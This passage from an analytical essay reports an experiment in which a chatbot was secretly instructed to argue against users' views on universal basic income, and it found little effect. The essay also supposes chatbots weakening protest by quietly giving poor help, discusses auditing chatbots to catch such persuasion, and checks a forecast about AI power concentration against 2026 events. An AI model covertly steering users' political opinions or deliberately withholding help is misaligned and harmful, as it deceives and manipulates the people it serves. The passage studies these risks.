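But people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics, for a median of 14 minutes. A company that wanted to calm the public would have to influence people who were using a chatbot for other things, such as planning a holiday. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' own chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against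 their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| Treatment | Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

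Covert persuasion was so weak partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Even then, 40 percent never saw a mention. The covert arguments also had little effect on the people they did reach, because a passing remark in a conversation about budgeting is much weaker than a long argument. The estimated effect among those people was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings changed their minds no more than others.

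Participants who used the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other participants during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers to a competitor, but the risk would be smaller if people could not leave, as in the town.

The 1 percentage point effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If it were real and half of voters used the same chatbot, it would shift half a percent of the electorate and change the margin by one point, enough to decide a very close election. Velez and colleagues tested a single issue and only changed the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect. They think outside auditors could catch such an attempt by repeatedly asking chatbots the same questions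 and comparing the answers.

A chatbot could also weaken protest in a way the experiment didn't cover, by giving poor help to someone who asks how to appeal a refused benefit or find others with the same complaint. The user raises the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up, and auditors might find a missing suggestion harder to spot than a biased argument. Nobody has yet tested this on a comparable scale. The backlash of 2026 at least shows that widespread use of chatbots has not prevented protest so far.

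### Checking the concentration-risk forecast

The concentration-risk post lists developments that would raise or lower the estimated chance of stable autocracy. Four have dates or rates that events in 2026 can begin to test.

| Development | Effect on the author's estimate | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major jurisdictions restrict AI companies' lobbying or donations before 2027 | Lower | Congress has passed no such law |
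| Lobbying spending more than triples each year for two more years | Higher | It rose by 10 to 100 percent in the combined figures |
| White-collar job losses visibly accelerate in 2025 and 2026 without a response from legislators | Higher | Unclear |
| International coordination on AI fails to appear by 2026 | Higher | Only voluntary promises |

The lobbying test is clearly failing, which should lower the estimate of how fast capture grows. Only Anthropic's first-quarter figure passed the threefold mark, and it started from a very low base.

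The evidence on job losses is less clear. Wooldridge cites a poll in which 40 percent of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28 percent two years earlier, but this doesn't show how many have lost one. In May 2026, American workers still used generative AI for only a small share of their working hours, which makes very large job losses by then unlikely. Legislators have proposed at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to a count cited by POGO, and about half are meant to reduce harms.

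Pessimism about international coordination was mostly justified. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises some outside testing and shared warnings about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

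The post's best-known date, the closing of the "intervention window" around 2027, is almost impossible to check because the post names no event that would mark it. The assumed delays are easier to test. If awareness began with the data-centre fights of 2025, the simulation's delay of two and a half years would put major legislation in late 2027 or 2028, while Trump can still veto it. A federal law limiting how companies use AI to set wages, price loans or refuse benefits would be strong evidence for course correction, if inspectors enforced it. If voters kept electing candidates who promised such a law and Congress still passed nothing by 2029, the case for capture would be stronger, although a veto alone could explain the delay.
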